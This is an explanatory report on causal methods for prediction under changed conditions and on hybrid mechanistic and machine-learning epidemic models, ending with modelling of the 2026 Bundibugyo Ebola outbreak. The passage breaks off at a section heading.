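Several methods try to find stable relationships by comparing data from different environments, such as hospitals or years. The best known is invariant causal prediction, introduced in *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (2015). It assumes that the process that produces the outcome is the same in every environment. The outcome should then depend on its direct causes in the same way everywhere, even if the causes themselves become more or less common. The method has three steps:

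1. Take every possible subset of the inputs.
2. Test whether the outcome depends on that subset in the same way in all environments.
3. Keep only the inputs that belong to every subset that passes.

The earlier example of colour and shape shows what a second environment adds. Suppose that developers now have two equally large training sets. Colour agrees with the correct label 90% of the time in one and 80% in the other, and shape agrees 75% of the time in both:

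| Rule | First training set | Second training set | In use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow colour | 90% | 80% | 10% |
| Follow shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |

A model trained on the pooled data still predicts from colour, which is right 85% of the time. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the error in the worst training environment, would also produce a model that uses colour, because colour is right 80% of the time in its worse environment and shape only 75%. But comparing the two sets shows that only colour's reliability varies.

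Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) tries to use this difference without testing every subset of inputs, which is impractical for images. It divides the model into a representation φ, which turns raw inputs into features, and a classifier f, which turns those features into a prediction. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, give the objective as

minimise the sum over environments of error(f ∘ φ), provided that the same f is optimal in every environment

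If φ keeps only colour, the best f assigns a probability of 90% to the label that the colour suggests in the first set and 80% in the second. No single f is optimal in both, so IRM rejects colour. If φ keeps only shape, the best f assigns 75% to the label that the shape suggests in both sets, so IRM accepts shape. IRM rejects colour only if the error measure scores probabilities. If it counted wrong labels instead, following the colour would be the best rule in both sets, and IRM would accept colour.

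Invariant causal prediction would identify no causes in this example. It selects only the inputs that appear in every subset that passes its test, and the empty subset also passes because the two classes are equally common in both sets. The method could identify shape only with another environment in which the mix of shapes differed enough to make one class more common. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, note that in practice the method often returns few or no causes, either because the environments are too similar or because a hidden variable affects both the inputs and the outcome.

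The environments also need enough data. With about 100 labelled objects from each, the gap between 90% and 80% is two standard errors wide, just enough to detect. If colour agreed 90% and 89% of the time, detecting the gap would take about 7,500 objects from each.

Kostin and colleagues point out that even unlimited data from the training environments can't show which relationships will hold in a new one. If colour had agreed with the label 90% of the time in both sets, it would have looked as stable as shape. If two hospitals both send asthmatic patients to intensive care, the asthma rule passes the test at both. Comparing the hospitals helps only if they already differ in the practice that will later change.

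### Applying results to a new population

Transportability, a theory developed by Elias Bareinboim and Judea Pearl, starts from knowledge of what differs between two populations. The investigator draws a causal diagram and adds a node with arrows to every variable whose mechanism differs between the populations. The diagram shows which relationships carry over and which must be measured again.

Suppose that a trial finds that 4% of treated patients under 65 die and 20% of older ones. In the trial, 20% of patients were older, so 7.2% of them died overall. In a second city, half the patients are older. If the cities differ only in their patients' ages, the extra node points to age alone, and the results carry over with new weights:

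P*(death | do(treatment)) = Σ P(death | do(treatment), age) × P*(age)

The sum runs over the age groups, and the asterisks mark the new city. The predicted death rate there is 12%. But if a new variant has made the disease deadlier at every age, the extra node also points to death, and the trial's results no longer determine the death rate in the new city.

The method also shows which inputs a predictive model can safely use. In an example from Kostin and colleagues, a model predicts skin cancer in a population with a different skin tone from the one it was trained on. Causes of the cancer, such as sun exposure, are safe inputs if the disease process is the same in both populations. One symptom looks different on the new population's skin, so the model should ignore it. A second symptom may or may not have changed, and if it hasn't, leaving it out would make the predictions less accurate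 for no benefit.

Transportability therefore requires both a correct diagram and a correct list of what changed. When these do not determine an answer, researchers may still be able to calculate limits on it. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) develops a way to find the highest error a model could have in a new environment, given the assumptions. But the limit is reliable only if the diagram is correct, and in a new epidemic researchers may not yet know which mechanisms have changed.

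### Do causal models do better in practice?

The largest direct test, Nastl and Hardt's *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), found no advantage for causal predictors. It used 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset had natural subgroups, so they could train models on some groups and test them on others. They sorted the inputs by causal role, using published research and, for some medical tasks, expert advice. To predict diabetes, for instance, they classed education and past smoking as causes and high blood pressure as an effect. They classed obesity as "arguably causal" because diabetes treatment can also lead to weight gain.

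The main comparison covered about 42,000 trained models. In all 16 tasks, the models that used every input were the most accurate on both familiar and new groups, within the margin of error. In seven tasks, models restricted to clear causes did little more than predict the most common outcome for everyone. The causal models' accuracy also fell at least as much as that of the other models when they moved to a new group, except for one model of hospital deaths, whose accuracy was stable because it almost always predicted survival.

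Adding effects of the outcome to the causes also improved accuracy on new groups in all five tasks that had such inputs. Nastl and Hardt could run IRM and four other causal training methods on eight tasks, and these methods never beat standard models trained on the arguably causal inputs. Invariant causal prediction found any causes in only one of the six tasks on which they tried it.

One weakness of the comparison is that the causal models often had much less information. For predicting hospital deaths, Nastl and Hardt classed only 5 of 7,491 inputs as clear causes. However, the broader selection for that task had 1,445 inputs and did no better than the full set. They also tried 500 random subsets for each task, and almost none beat the full set. The few that did were all for predicting whether pupils would answer a question correctly, and each left out the skill being tested, which is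 almost certainly a cause.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) had earlier reached a similar conclusion for images in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. They compared nine algorithms on seven datasets and found that careful ordinary training matched or beat the specialised methods. They also argued that a method is incomplete unless it includes a way to choose its settings. Developers cannot tune a model on a new environment if they have no data from it, so a result that depends on such tuning overstates what the method can do.

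More recent results are mixed. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) tested methods that adapt a model using unlabelled images from the new environment. On three benchmarks with strong spurious correlations, most existing methods helped little, and some did worse than ordinary training. Many of them train the model to represent old and new inputs similarly, which can match backgrounds instead of objects. The paper's own method raised accuracy by 38.9% on one benchmark and 49.5% on another, but by only 6.6% on coloured digits.

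*CAFE* (2026) offers some evidence that causal information helps. It uses an approximate causal diagram to guide an automatic search for useful combinations of inputs. When the researchers disturbed the inputs but left the causal mechanisms unchanged, its performance fell about a quarter to a third as much as that of the best correlation-based methods. That test suits a causal method by design. In a fairer test on American census data, *CAFE* kept 91% to 95% of its performance in new states and later years. In two of the three comparisons, one correlation-based method did worse than the original inputs alone. Unlike the causal models in Nastl and Hardt's study, *CAFE* uses the diagram as guidance rather than as a strict filter.

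The test closest to a new crisis is that of *CAMO*, a method for classifying social media posts about disasters. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained it on three types of disaster, such as floods and wildfires, and tested it on a fourth. Its training discourages the use of features that reveal the type of disaster, much as Trivedi and colleagues discouraged the use of features that revealed an X-ray's source. *CAMO* identified informative posts with an average accuracy of 90.3%, compared with 89.1% for the next best method. It was the best method for hurricanes and wildfires but not for earthquakes or floods. *CAMO* also combines text and images in a new way, so the small gain may not come from its causal component.

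The component also does not test whether any feature is a cause. It assumes that the features that do not reveal the type of disaster are the causal ones. Mesinovic and colleagues use the term "causal-washing" for describing methods in causal language without strong evidence. They describe a gene-network benchmark in which established methods that used experimental data at first did no better than methods that used only observational data. Methods from a later competition made better use of the experimental data and did much better, so the early result was due to the methods rather than a lack of useful information in the experiments.

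### When causal information helps

The theoretical guarantee covers only the worst case. If a model includes all the direct causes of the outcome, and the process that produces the outcome stays the same, using only those causes gives the best worst-case performance under arbitrarily large changes to the inputs, but not necessarily the best performance under a particular change. In the colour example, the shape rule stays 75% accurate, while the colour rule's accuracy could fall to zero. But if the colour rule stays 90% accurate, choosing the shape rule lowers accuracy by 15 percentage points.

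Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how likely and how large the change in conditions is. Suppose that colour's accuracy either stays at 90% or falls to 10%. Following shape then gives higher expected accuracy only if the chance of a fall is more than about 19%. The groups in Nastl and Hardt's datasets mostly differed in milder ways, so using only causal inputs rarely improved accuracy. In their simulations, causal inputs did best only after a strong shift. If two groups contain the same kinds of people in different proportions, the best predictor for one is also the best for the other, so there is no reason to discard useful inputs.

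The type of shift matters as much as its size. Causal predictors are robust to changes in the inputs but not to concept shift, so a new variant or treatment can make them wrong too. Nastl and Hardt give the example of smaller classes, which improved student results in Tennessee but much less in California. Class size may be a cause in both states, but its effect depends on other conditions.

Missing causes are another reason using every input often works better. Suppose that within each of several cities, districts with more crowded housing have more infections, but the most crowded city now has the fewest infections because a large earlier wave left many residents immune. A model trained on all the districts without data on immunity would treat crowding as protective. An antibody survey of blood donors does not cause or prevent infections, but including its results as an input would help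 correct this error because they reflect immunity.

Reddy and colleagues showed that this kind of hidden variable can explain the success of models that use every input. When its distribution differs between environments, a model has to learn relationships specific to each environment, and non-causal inputs can supply the necessary information. In their simulation, plain regression, IRM, group DRO and a related method all got the direction of the relationship wrong. These methods all search for one predictor that works in every environment, but none could be built from the recorded inputs.

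A wrong causal diagram can also remove the benefit. When Nastl and Hardt ran a standard algorithm for discovering causes, it listed the number of weeks someone had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, though they considered it an effect. Kostin and colleagues note that if there are hidden common causes, even a complete diagram can leave as many as 2^(d/4) candidate sets of inputs, where d is the number of inputs. With 40 inputs, that is up to 1,024 sets.

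A few labelled cases from the new environment can help to choose between them. Kostin and colleagues analysed linear models trained on plentiful old data, with each model using a different set of inputs that might be stable. The number of new cases needed to identify the best one is roughly proportional to

log(number of candidates) / margin

The margin is the difference in error between the best candidate and the others. Halving it doubles the number of cases required, and no algorithm can avoid this. Large shifts tend to produce large margins, so causal knowledge saves the most data when conditions have changed the most. This is encouraging for the early weeks of a crisis, but only if at least one candidate model still works.

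Developers can also take a middle course between using all inputs and using only the causes. *Adaptive-CaRe* (Bhasker, Kolbinger and colleagues, 2026) penalises a model during training for relying on inputs that an algorithm has not identified as possible causes of the outcome or as sharing a hidden common cause with it. The penalty applies equally to misleading correlations and reliable symptoms, since both are non-causal. Developers can adjust its strength, but to do so they need to judge how much conditions are likely to change.

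The benchmark results do not solve the problem with the asthma rule, because they measure how well models predict outcomes, not what happens when a hospital changes patients' treatment in response to the predictions. Nastl and Hardt themselves name pneumonia deaths outside hospital as a case where causal methods may be useful.

### Who decides what counts as a shortcut?

The asthma correlation is useful to an insurer but dangerous when a doctor uses it to decide whom to send home. The records are the same in both cases, so no analysis of them alone can determine whether the correlation is a shortcut. Someone has to specify what the model is for and know which conditions behind the data will change when it is used. This meant knowing how hospitals treated asthmatic patients in the first case, and knowing that doctors draw surgical ink marks after they become suspicious in the case of the skin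 cancer images.

Caruana and colleagues built a model that lets experts apply such knowledge. It gives each input a curve showing how it raises or lowers the risk score, and adds a few charts for pairs of inputs. On 14,199 pneumonia patients, it had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest, so being readable did not make it less accurate. The model learned the asthma rule again. It also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk, which researchers on the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care, but recommended investigating before changing the model.

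Other curves reflected how hospitals had recorded the data. Staff had recorded a heart rate of zero for 91% of patients, because they entered zero for any rate they considered normal or had not measured. Patients without a result for one kidney test had a lower predicted risk, probably because doctors rarely ordered it for people who seemed well. In a pandemic, a hospital might start giving everyone that test, and a missing result would no longer be a sign of health.

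An expert can remove the asthma curve or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Removing it makes the model treat asthma as neutral, which still underestimates the danger of sending asthmatic patients home. If developers delete asthma from the data and retrain, related inputs such as wheezing may partly replace it. Redrawing the curve requires an estimate of how many asthmatic patients would die without intensive care, which has to come from outside the dataset.

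Expert review has limits. The asthma rule was easy to catch because it contradicted what doctors believed, but a shortcut that agrees with medical opinion may go unnoticed. Experts can also be wrong about which inputs will be useful. Nastl and Hardt found that removing an obvious cause improved the predictions in the pupils' task, and they could not explain why.

In a new epidemic, doctors know little about the disease, but they still know whom their hospital admits, why it orders a test and where its records come from. That kind of knowledge would have been enough to reject the X-ray datasets that compared adults with young children.

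## How can machine learning be combined with models of how disease spreads?

Epidemiologists know part of the causal structure of a new epidemic before it starts. People catch the disease from others who have it, stay infectious for a while, and then recover or die. A mechanistic model represents this process with equations instead of learning it from past outbreaks. Hybrid models keep these equations and use machine learning to estimate what nobody knows in advance, such as how often people will meet. Hybrids did better than pure machine learning in several tests under changed conditions, but nearly all of those tests were retrospective. Hybrids also go wrong when the equations leave out something important.

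### The SIR model

The epidemic model that D'Amour and colleagues used is called the SIR model. With S, I and R as the susceptible, infectious and recovered shares of the population, its equations are:

dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − γI

dR/dt = γI

Here β is the transmission rate and γ is the recovery rate, which equals 1 divided by the average infectious period. New infections are proportional to S × I because each one requires a meeting between a susceptible and an infectious person.

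The early growth rate is therefore β − γ per day, and the reproduction number is β/γ. If the reproduction number is 2.5 and people stay infectious for five days, then γ is 0.2, β is 0.5 and the growth rate is 0.3 per day, so infections double every ln 2/0.3 = 2.3 days. If everyone halves their contacts, β falls to 0.25 and the growth rate to 0.05, so infections double every 14 days. In a large country that starts with 100 infected people, about 810,000 would be infected after 30 days without the reduction in contacts, and about 450 with it.

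The model can estimate what would happen if people halved their contacts, even if nobody has ever done so before. The transmission rate is the number of contacts a person has per day multiplied by the probability that a contact transmits the disease. A lockdown changes the number of contacts but not the biology, so a modeller can represent it by changing only that number. A curve fitted to early case counts can't be adjusted this way, because it describes only the daily growth in infections, a factor of 1.35, and has no separate term for contacts.

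The answer still depends on facts that early case counts do not supply. Growth reveals only the difference between β and γ, as in the simulation by D'Amour and colleagues. All three epidemics in this table double every 2.3 days at first:

| Infectious period | Reproduction number | After everyone halves their contacts |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 days | 1.75 | Infections halve every 14 days |
| 5 days | 2.5 | Infections double every 14 days |
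| 10 days | 4 | Infections double every 7 days |

With only case counts, a government could not tell whether halving contacts would end the epidemic. *Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health* (2020) notes that mechanistic models allow rudimentary forecasts with minimal data, but that modellers must check how much the forecasts change when the assumptions do. The SIR equations treat infection as a smooth flow. When only a few people are infected, chance matters more, so modellers often use a branching process instead, as they did for Ebola in 2026.

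### Learning the parameters from data

One way to build a hybrid is to keep the equations and let an algorithm find the numbers in them. Wang, Maddix and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Physics-based and Data-driven modeling for Learning Dynamical Systems*, call their version AutoODE. It works as follows:

1. Start with random values for the unknown parameters and for quantities that nobody observes, such as the initial number of susceptible people.
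2. Solve the equations numerically to get a predicted curve.
3. Measure the gap between this curve and the reported figures.
4. Adjust all the values by gradient descent to reduce the gap, and repeat.
5. Once the gap stops shrinking, run the equations forward to get a forecast.

The COVID-19 version of AutoODE adds groups for people who are incubating the disease and for unreported cases. It lets the transmission rate change over time and learns how strongly neighbouring American states affect each other. Wang and colleagues compared its seven-day forecasts with those of six deep learning models in three weeks of 2020. The average errors were:

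| Week beginning | Infected, AutoODE | Infected, best deep model | Deaths, AutoODE | Deaths, best deep model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 July | 818 | 4,155 | 109 | 99 |
| 23 August | 514 | 559 | 41 | 30 |
| 6 September | 600 | 728 | 39 | 33 |

AutoODE had the lowest error for infections every week, but a deep learning model always did better on deaths. The paper's headline result, a 57.4% lower error than the best deep learning model, depends heavily on the July week. In August the advantage for infections was only 8%.

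Wang and colleagues suspected that distribution shift had hurt the deep learning models, and tested this on simulated epidemics. The training epidemics had transmission rates between 0.45 and 0.9, and the test epidemics had rates between 0.3 and 0.45, as stricter social distancing might produce. The errors of four deep learning models rose to between 2.6 and 3.9 times their previous level, while AutoODE's error rose only from 0.89 to 0.91. In a simpler test, the researchers trained models to continue sine waves and then moved the waves up by 1, and the errors grew about 70-fold or more.

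AutoODE had two advantages in the epidemic test. It contained the equations that had generated the data, and the researchers refitted it to the start of each test epidemic, while the deep learning models had to apply what they had learned from other epidemics. The result therefore shows that a change in parameters does little harm to a model with the right equations and enough new data to refit it. It does not show how well AutoODE would perform with the wrong equations. The forecasts of real COVID-19 cases are better evidence of that, and AutoODE's advantage in those forecasts was less consistent.

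### Corrections and penalties

Another design leaves the mechanistic model unchanged and uses machine learning to correct its output. If the model predicted 1,000, 1,200 and 1,500 cases in the last three weeks and hospitals reported 800, 960 and 1,200, a learned correction would multiply the next prediction by 0.8. Kandula and Shaman improved Google's flu estimates in much the same way. But the correction is itself a correlation. If the gap arose because a fifth of patients never got tested, and testing then expands, the correction will make the forecasts worse.

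*A Generalizable Physics-Enhanced State Space Model for Long-Term Dynamics Forecasting* (2025) presents a related method, which refines its predicted trajectory as new observations arrive to account for outside influences that change over time, such as temperature. The method forecast COVID-19 better than competing methods. In an experiment with drone data, adding the physics-based component cut the average error by 12% on an interpolation task and by 64% on an extrapolation task.

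Developers can also use the equations as a penalty during training. A neural network then takes a date as its input and outputs S, I and R for that date, and training minimises

error on the data + w × violation of the equations

For example, the violation measures how far the slope of the network's curve for I differs from βSI − γI. A large w forces the curve to follow the equations even where the real epidemic does not, and a small w lets the network fit noise. *Approaching epidemiological dynamics of COVID-19 with physics-informed neural networks* (2023) used the SIR equations in this way and tested the method on simulated epidemics from a more detailed model and on German data from March to July 2021. It found that the simple equations were enough to approximate more complicated dynamics.

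Networks of this kind can fit a past period well, but Wang and colleagues argue that they cannot forecast at all, because every future date lies outside the range of dates in the training data. Developers could also apply the penalty to future dates, since it requires no observations. But the forecast would then come from the equations, and the network would only solve them.

### Simulating individual people

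The SIR equations treat everyone in a group as identical. An agent-based model instead simulates people one by one. Chopra, Rodríguez and colleagues (2022), in *Differentiable Agent-based Epidemiology*, built one called GradABM, in which each person has an age, a disease stage and a set of contacts. A susceptible person's probability of infection in one time step is

1 − e^(−λ)

where λ is the sum of the transmission rates from that person's infectious contacts. With three such contacts at a rate of 0.1 each, λ is 0.3 and the probability is about 26%.

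These models are hard to fit to data. Gradient descent depends on how the result changes when a parameter changes slightly, but a simulated person either catches the disease or does not, so a tiny change in a parameter usually makes no difference. In GradABM, Chopra and colleagues replaced these yes-or-no outcomes with smooth approximations, which make the whole simulation differentiable. A neural network can then estimate the simulation's parameters from insurance claims, symptom surveys and other data. Training adjusts the network until simulated deaths match reported ones. Each adjustment requires a full run of the simulation, but GradABM can simulate 800,000 people over 133 steps in four seconds on a graphics processor.

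Chopra and colleagues tested GradABM on COVID-19 deaths in ten Massachusetts counties. They divided the sum of the forecast errors by the sum of the actual deaths, which gave 0.97 for GradABM and 8.75 for an agent-based model whose parameters came from experts and a random search. GradABM was far more accurate than the other model but only slightly better than a forecast of no deaths, which would have scored 1. It did much better on influenza than on COVID-19, scoring 0.41 compared with 0.57 for the expert version.

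*DEpiABS* (Gao, Li and An, 2026) removed the neural network and put more detail into the simulation. The simulated people can catch the disease again after it mutates, and they have to earn money and buy supplies, so they may not be able to stay at home. The model scored 0.92 on COVID-19 deaths and 0.32 on influenza without using surveys or other extra data. The COVID-19 score is still not much better than the score from forecasting no deaths.

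GradABM's neural network can also fail the way other correlational models do. It learns how symptom surveys relate to transmission. If people answer the surveys differently in a later wave, it will output the wrong parameters even though the simulation's equations are right.

Such a model may be more useful for comparing policies than for forecasting. Early in the vaccination campaign, governments had to decide whether to delay second doses so that more people could get a first one. Nobody knew how well a single dose worked, so Chopra and colleagues ran the simulation with protection levels from 50% to 80%. Delaying led to fewer deaths when a single dose gave more than 60% protection, which matched earlier studies. From this result, a government would know that it needs to find out whether a single dose gives more than 60% protection.

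### Training on simulated outbreaks

Wang and colleagues concluded that deep learning can forecast accurately only if the training data cover the conditions in which people will use the model. Real data cannot cover those conditions for a new disease, but mechanistic models can simulate any number of outbreaks.

In *Synthetic method of analogues for emerging infectious disease forecasting* (2025), Murph, Gibson and colleagues adapted an older method that searches past epidemics for periods resembling the last few weeks and uses what happened next as the forecast. They replaced the past epidemics with outbreaks simulated from the SIR equations, with reproduction numbers from about 1.1 to 19.2. To make the outbreaks more realistic, they joined several into successive waves and added noise. The method compares the last five weeks of real data with 18,387 simulated segments, selects the 4,422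 most similar and forecasts the median of what followed them, so it doesn't require an estimate of the new disease's transmission rate.

This method had a lower average error than about 78% of the models in the Forecast Hub on American COVID-19 cases from August 2020 to March 2023. Murph and colleagues do not claim it is better than those models. They trained it only on simulated data, but they could see how accurate it was on real data while developing it, and they had far more time than teams working during the pandemic. The method also missed a fall in cases shortly before October 2020.

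*Leveraging synthetic and genetic data to improve epidemic forecasting* (Osthus, Murph and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, describes deep learning models trained to forecast COVID-19 without any COVID-19 data. Some learned from past outbreaks of other respiratory diseases, some from simulated outbreaks and some from both. Training on simulated outbreaks worked better than training on real ones, and using both worked best. This remained broadly true when every model had the same number of training examples.

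The researchers then trained a classifier to tell the simulated data from the real data on other diseases, and applied it to COVID-19. It classed over 90% of the COVID-19 examples as more likely to be simulated than to come from the other diseases. The covariate shift to COVID-19 was therefore smaller from the simulations than from past respiratory diseases. The simulations covered a wider range of outbreaks, so more of the COVID-19 data fell within the training distribution.

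Osthus and colleagues also gave some models a separate case count for each variant of the virus. These models did better, mainly when cases were falling or about to fall. At the peak of the Omicron wave in New Mexico, they correctly forecast a steep drop, while the models that had only total cases predicted little change. But reports on variants arrived too late to make these forecasts at the time. The researchers' models also beat several forecasts made in real time, but they had the advantage of corrected case data and a simulator developed after the pandemic.

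### Testing policies in a learned model

In *EpiWorld*, Memon, Su and colleagues (2026) use a language model to propose epidemic measures, such as mask rules or closures, and a neural network, which they call a world model, to predict the hospital admissions that would follow. The world model learns most of its behaviour from data, but its design accounts for the delay between infection and admission and for spread between states. One component is tied to the SIR equations, and removing it raised the error at the peak on unfamiliar data from 0.414 to 0.734.

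For the main test on real data, the researchers trained the world model on American data from December 2020 to September 2021 and tested it on the Omicron wave of early 2022. The abstract says that it had the lowest OOD error at the peak of all the forecasting methods. This is true of two simulated datasets, but the paper's own results contradict it for the real one. A Bayesian mechanistic model called epidemia, which had learned the effect of policies from the earlier waves, did better at the Omicron peak. EARTH, a neural network that also models spread between regions, had a lower average error:

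| Model | Peak error, familiar conditions | Peak error, Omicron | Average error, Omicron |
|---|---|---|---|
| epidemia, pretrained on earlier waves | 0.430 | 0.310 | 0.280 |
| epidemia, fitted to three weeks of data | 2.400 | 0.910 | 0.860 |
| Compartmental-GP | 0.332 | 1.102 | 1.068 |
| EARTH, given policy data | 0.361 | 0.451 | 0.224 |
| EpiWorld | 0.339 | 0.414 | 0.237 |

The errors are on a logarithmic scale, where 0.4 means being wrong by a factor of about 1.5. EpiWorld was a good model but not the best on either measure. The mechanistic models varied even more in accuracy than the neural networks. Compartmental-GP, which is based on epidemic equations, was the most accurate at the peak in familiar conditions and the least accurate during Omicron. The two versions of epidemia share a basic structure, so the large difference between their errors suggests that three weeks of data was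 too little to estimate the effect of a policy.

EpiWorld's 95% intervals, based on five versions of the world model, were too narrow and contained only about 68% of the outcomes. But the five versions' predictions differed more when the forecast was worse (rank correlation 0.83), so a user could treat large differences as a warning.

Memon and colleagues also report that EpiWorld's policies would have reduced hospital admissions during Omicron by 59% compared with the policies that states adopted. That figure comes from the world model, and nobody can observe what would have happened. For a simulated COVID-19 epidemic, the researchers checked the policies in the simulator that had produced the training data, and the reduction was 25.5%, compared with 22.0% in the world model. The close match is good evidence that the world model had learned the simulator, but not that either predicts how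 real people respond to a policy.

After each batch of simulations, the system also stores lessons for later use. Lessons learned in some states helped in others when the epidemic was similar. But when the researchers applied lessons from Omicron to a simulated first wave, hospital admissions rose by 12.1% on average. Most of the increase came from Nevada, and admissions fell slightly in two of the five states.

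The paper gives two explanations. Its main text says stricter measures achieved little during Omicron, so the lessons led to too weak a response in a population without immunity. The appendix says the lessons had corrected a tendency to predict too many admissions, but the second world model already predicted too few. On either account, lessons that were useful under one set of conditions were harmful under another.

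### Predicting how people will respond

Most of these models must assume how often people will meet in the coming weeks. Phone location data can show how much people have moved, but not what they will do after a new rule takes effect. Mao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models*, try to fill this gap with a system called GABLE.

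GABLE starts from diaries in which French people had listed everyone they met on an ordinary day before the pandemic. A language model receives a diary, the person's age, the current restrictions and the state of the epidemic, and predicts which of the meetings would still take place. The system combines these predictions into a table of contacts between age groups, which feeds into a mechanistic model that forecasts hospital admissions for the following week. The language model then uses the forecast to revise the contacts.

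Before the pandemic, people averaged 12.7 contacts a day. For the first lockdown, three language models produced plausible averages of between 3.2 and 3.7, close to the 3.4 estimated from phone data. Mao and colleagues then made four-week forecasts from 13 starting points in autumn 2020. GABLE's weighted interval score averaged 1,298, compared with 2,443 for the same epidemic model using contacts based on phone data (lower is better). GABLE's 95% intervals contained 96% of the outcomes.

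The comparison was somewhat uneven, because the version based on phone data kept contacts at their last known level for all four weeks. When the researchers reconstructed past waves with phone data available throughout, the contact levels from the language models were not consistently better than those from the phone data.

GABLE's largest errors came in forecasts made shortly before France's second lockdown. They assumed that the existing restrictions would continue, so they predicted far too many contacts. When the researchers supplied the policies that France later adopted, the average error was 2.8% one week ahead and 21.7% four weeks ahead. GABLE therefore needs the government's decisions as an input, but it can estimate how people will react to them.

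GABLE can also distinguish between policies that look equally strict. Closing schools and waiting another week to relax the lockdown had the same score on a standard index of strictness, but GABLE projected that closing schools would reduce admissions by 11.4% and waiting would reduce them by 5.3%. France did neither, so there are no real outcomes to compare with these projections.

The language models may also have learned about the French epidemic from their training data. Mao and colleagues withheld the dates and the name of the disease, and found that revealing or hiding further clues made little difference. They acknowledge that this does not rule out the problem and that GABLE still needs a test in a new epidemic. They have tested it in only one country.

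### When the equations are wrong

A hybrid with the wrong equations can still fit the data. Mao and colleagues also ran their epidemic model with the pattern of who met whom fixed as it was before the pandemic, letting the model scale all contacts up or down together to match total hospital admissions. The total was only about 2% too high, but the model overestimated admissions of working-age adults by 24% and underestimated those of older people by 10%, errors that a health service would have missed if it checked only the total.

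Errors of this kind can also spoil forecasts. In the earlier example, the reproduction number is 2.5 and the infectious period is five days. After a wave that leaves 60% of people immune, each infected person infects 2.5 × 0.4 = 1 other, so the number of infections holds steady. If a variant then appears that spreads no more easily from person to person but can infect half of the immune people, the susceptible share rises from 40% to 70%, and infections double every 4.6 days.

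A hybrid that assumes lasting immunity cannot represent this change. If it keeps learning the transmission rate from new data, it will match the faster growth by raising β from 0.5 to 0.875, as if the variant were 75% more contagious. Its forecasts for the next few days will be accurate, but it will predict that infections peak after another 17% of the population have caught the variant, when the true figure is 30%. Early case counts cannot reveal the mistake because both explanations imply the same growth, but laboratory tests could reveal it by measuring whether antibodies from earlier infections still block the variant.

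Modellers can add the missing process, as Gao and colleagues did with mutation and reinfection, but each addition brings new parameters to estimate. Wang and colleagues warn that their method may not recover hidden quantities, such as the number of susceptible people, if these are only loosely related to what hospitals report. Adding detail may therefore leave a model underspecified, although a simpler model may omit the process that matters. This trade-off may be one reason mechanistic models did not clearly beat statistical ones in the Forecast Hub.

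## Which models guided the response to the 2026 Ebola outbreak?

On 15 May 2026, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda declared outbreaks of Bundibugyo virus disease, a type of Ebola spread through the body fluids of people who are ill or have died of it. By 29 November, Congo had 12,366 confirmed cases and 6,082 deaths, according to World Health Organization (WHO) figures in Infokava's *Ebola in Congo kills more than 6,000* (2026). The only Ebola outbreak that killed more people was the West African epidemic of 2014–2016. During the response, officials used travel data from phone records to decide where to prepare, and the CDC published scenarios from a mechanistic model. Machine learning played a much smaller part, and its best results come from a test on weeks that had already passed.

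### Few earlier outbreaks and late detection

ERR Novaator's *Kesk-Aafrika ebolapuhang möllas varjatult mitmeid kuid* reports that the virus had caused only two sizeable outbreaks before, in 2007 and 2012. By 2 June 2026, the new outbreak was already its largest on record, with 378 confirmed cases in the two countries. Any projection of thousands of cases therefore went far beyond what anyone had observed with this virus.

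The early data were also incomplete. Genetic analysis of 21 virus samples suggests that people began catching the virus in January or February. Doctors mistook early cases for malaria or typhoid. Samples from 5 May tested negative because the Bunia laboratory's standard Ebola test does not detect Bundibugyo virus, according to *Regional signals preceding the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (Bhadelia, Gikandi and Lassmann, 2026). On 24 May, Congo had 10 confirmed and 223 suspected deaths.

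Bhadelia and colleagues run BEACON, a programme that uses AI to help screen news and official announcements for unusual illness. In March and April, BEACON reported four clusters that looked like viral haemorrhagic fever: two in Congo, one in Burundi and one in South Sudan. Congo's health ministry acknowledged one of them, a suspected Ebola case in North Kivu, the same day BEACON asked about it, but never published the test results. Initial tests in the other three were negative, and nobody has publicly reported a cause for any of the four.

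None of these clusters has been linked to the outbreak, so they do not show that BEACON detected it early. Bhadelia and colleagues note that clusters of illness in the region often remain undiagnosed. Only laboratory work can show which screening alerts matter, and a test that misses the virus can wrongly end the investigation.

### The CDC's scenarios

On 5 June, the CDC published projections by Mooring, Koval and colleagues (2026), in *Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus*. Instead of compartment equations such as those of the SIR model, they used a branching process, which simulates individual chains of infection. It works as follows:

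1. Start with one person who caught the virus from an animal.
2. Draw at random how many people that person infects, and when. The average is the reproduction number.
3. Repeat this for every new case until the chain dies out or the simulation reaches 5,000 deaths.
4. Keep the simulation only if its first death came by 24 April and it reached an assumed number of deaths by 24 May. Continue until 500 simulations qualify.
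5. Run these 500 forward to 22 August, with 20%, 50%, 70% or 95% of people with symptoms going into isolation after an average of two days. Isolated people infect nobody else.

The researchers took the parameters, such as the time from infection to symptoms, from studies of earlier Ebola outbreaks, using figures for Bundibugyo virus where these existed. Because nobody knew how many people had died, they repeated the exercise for 50, 100 and 200 deaths. With 50 deaths, the results were:

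| Share of patients isolated | Chance of 20,000 or more cases | Chance of 4,000 or more deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 65% | 69% |
| 50% | 17% | 22% |
| 70% | 1% | 3% |

At 70% isolation, 6% of simulations reached 10,000 cases, but that share rose to 42% if 200 people had already died by 24 May. The projections therefore depended heavily on the true death toll by that date, which the early counts could not provide.

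### A borrowed reproduction number

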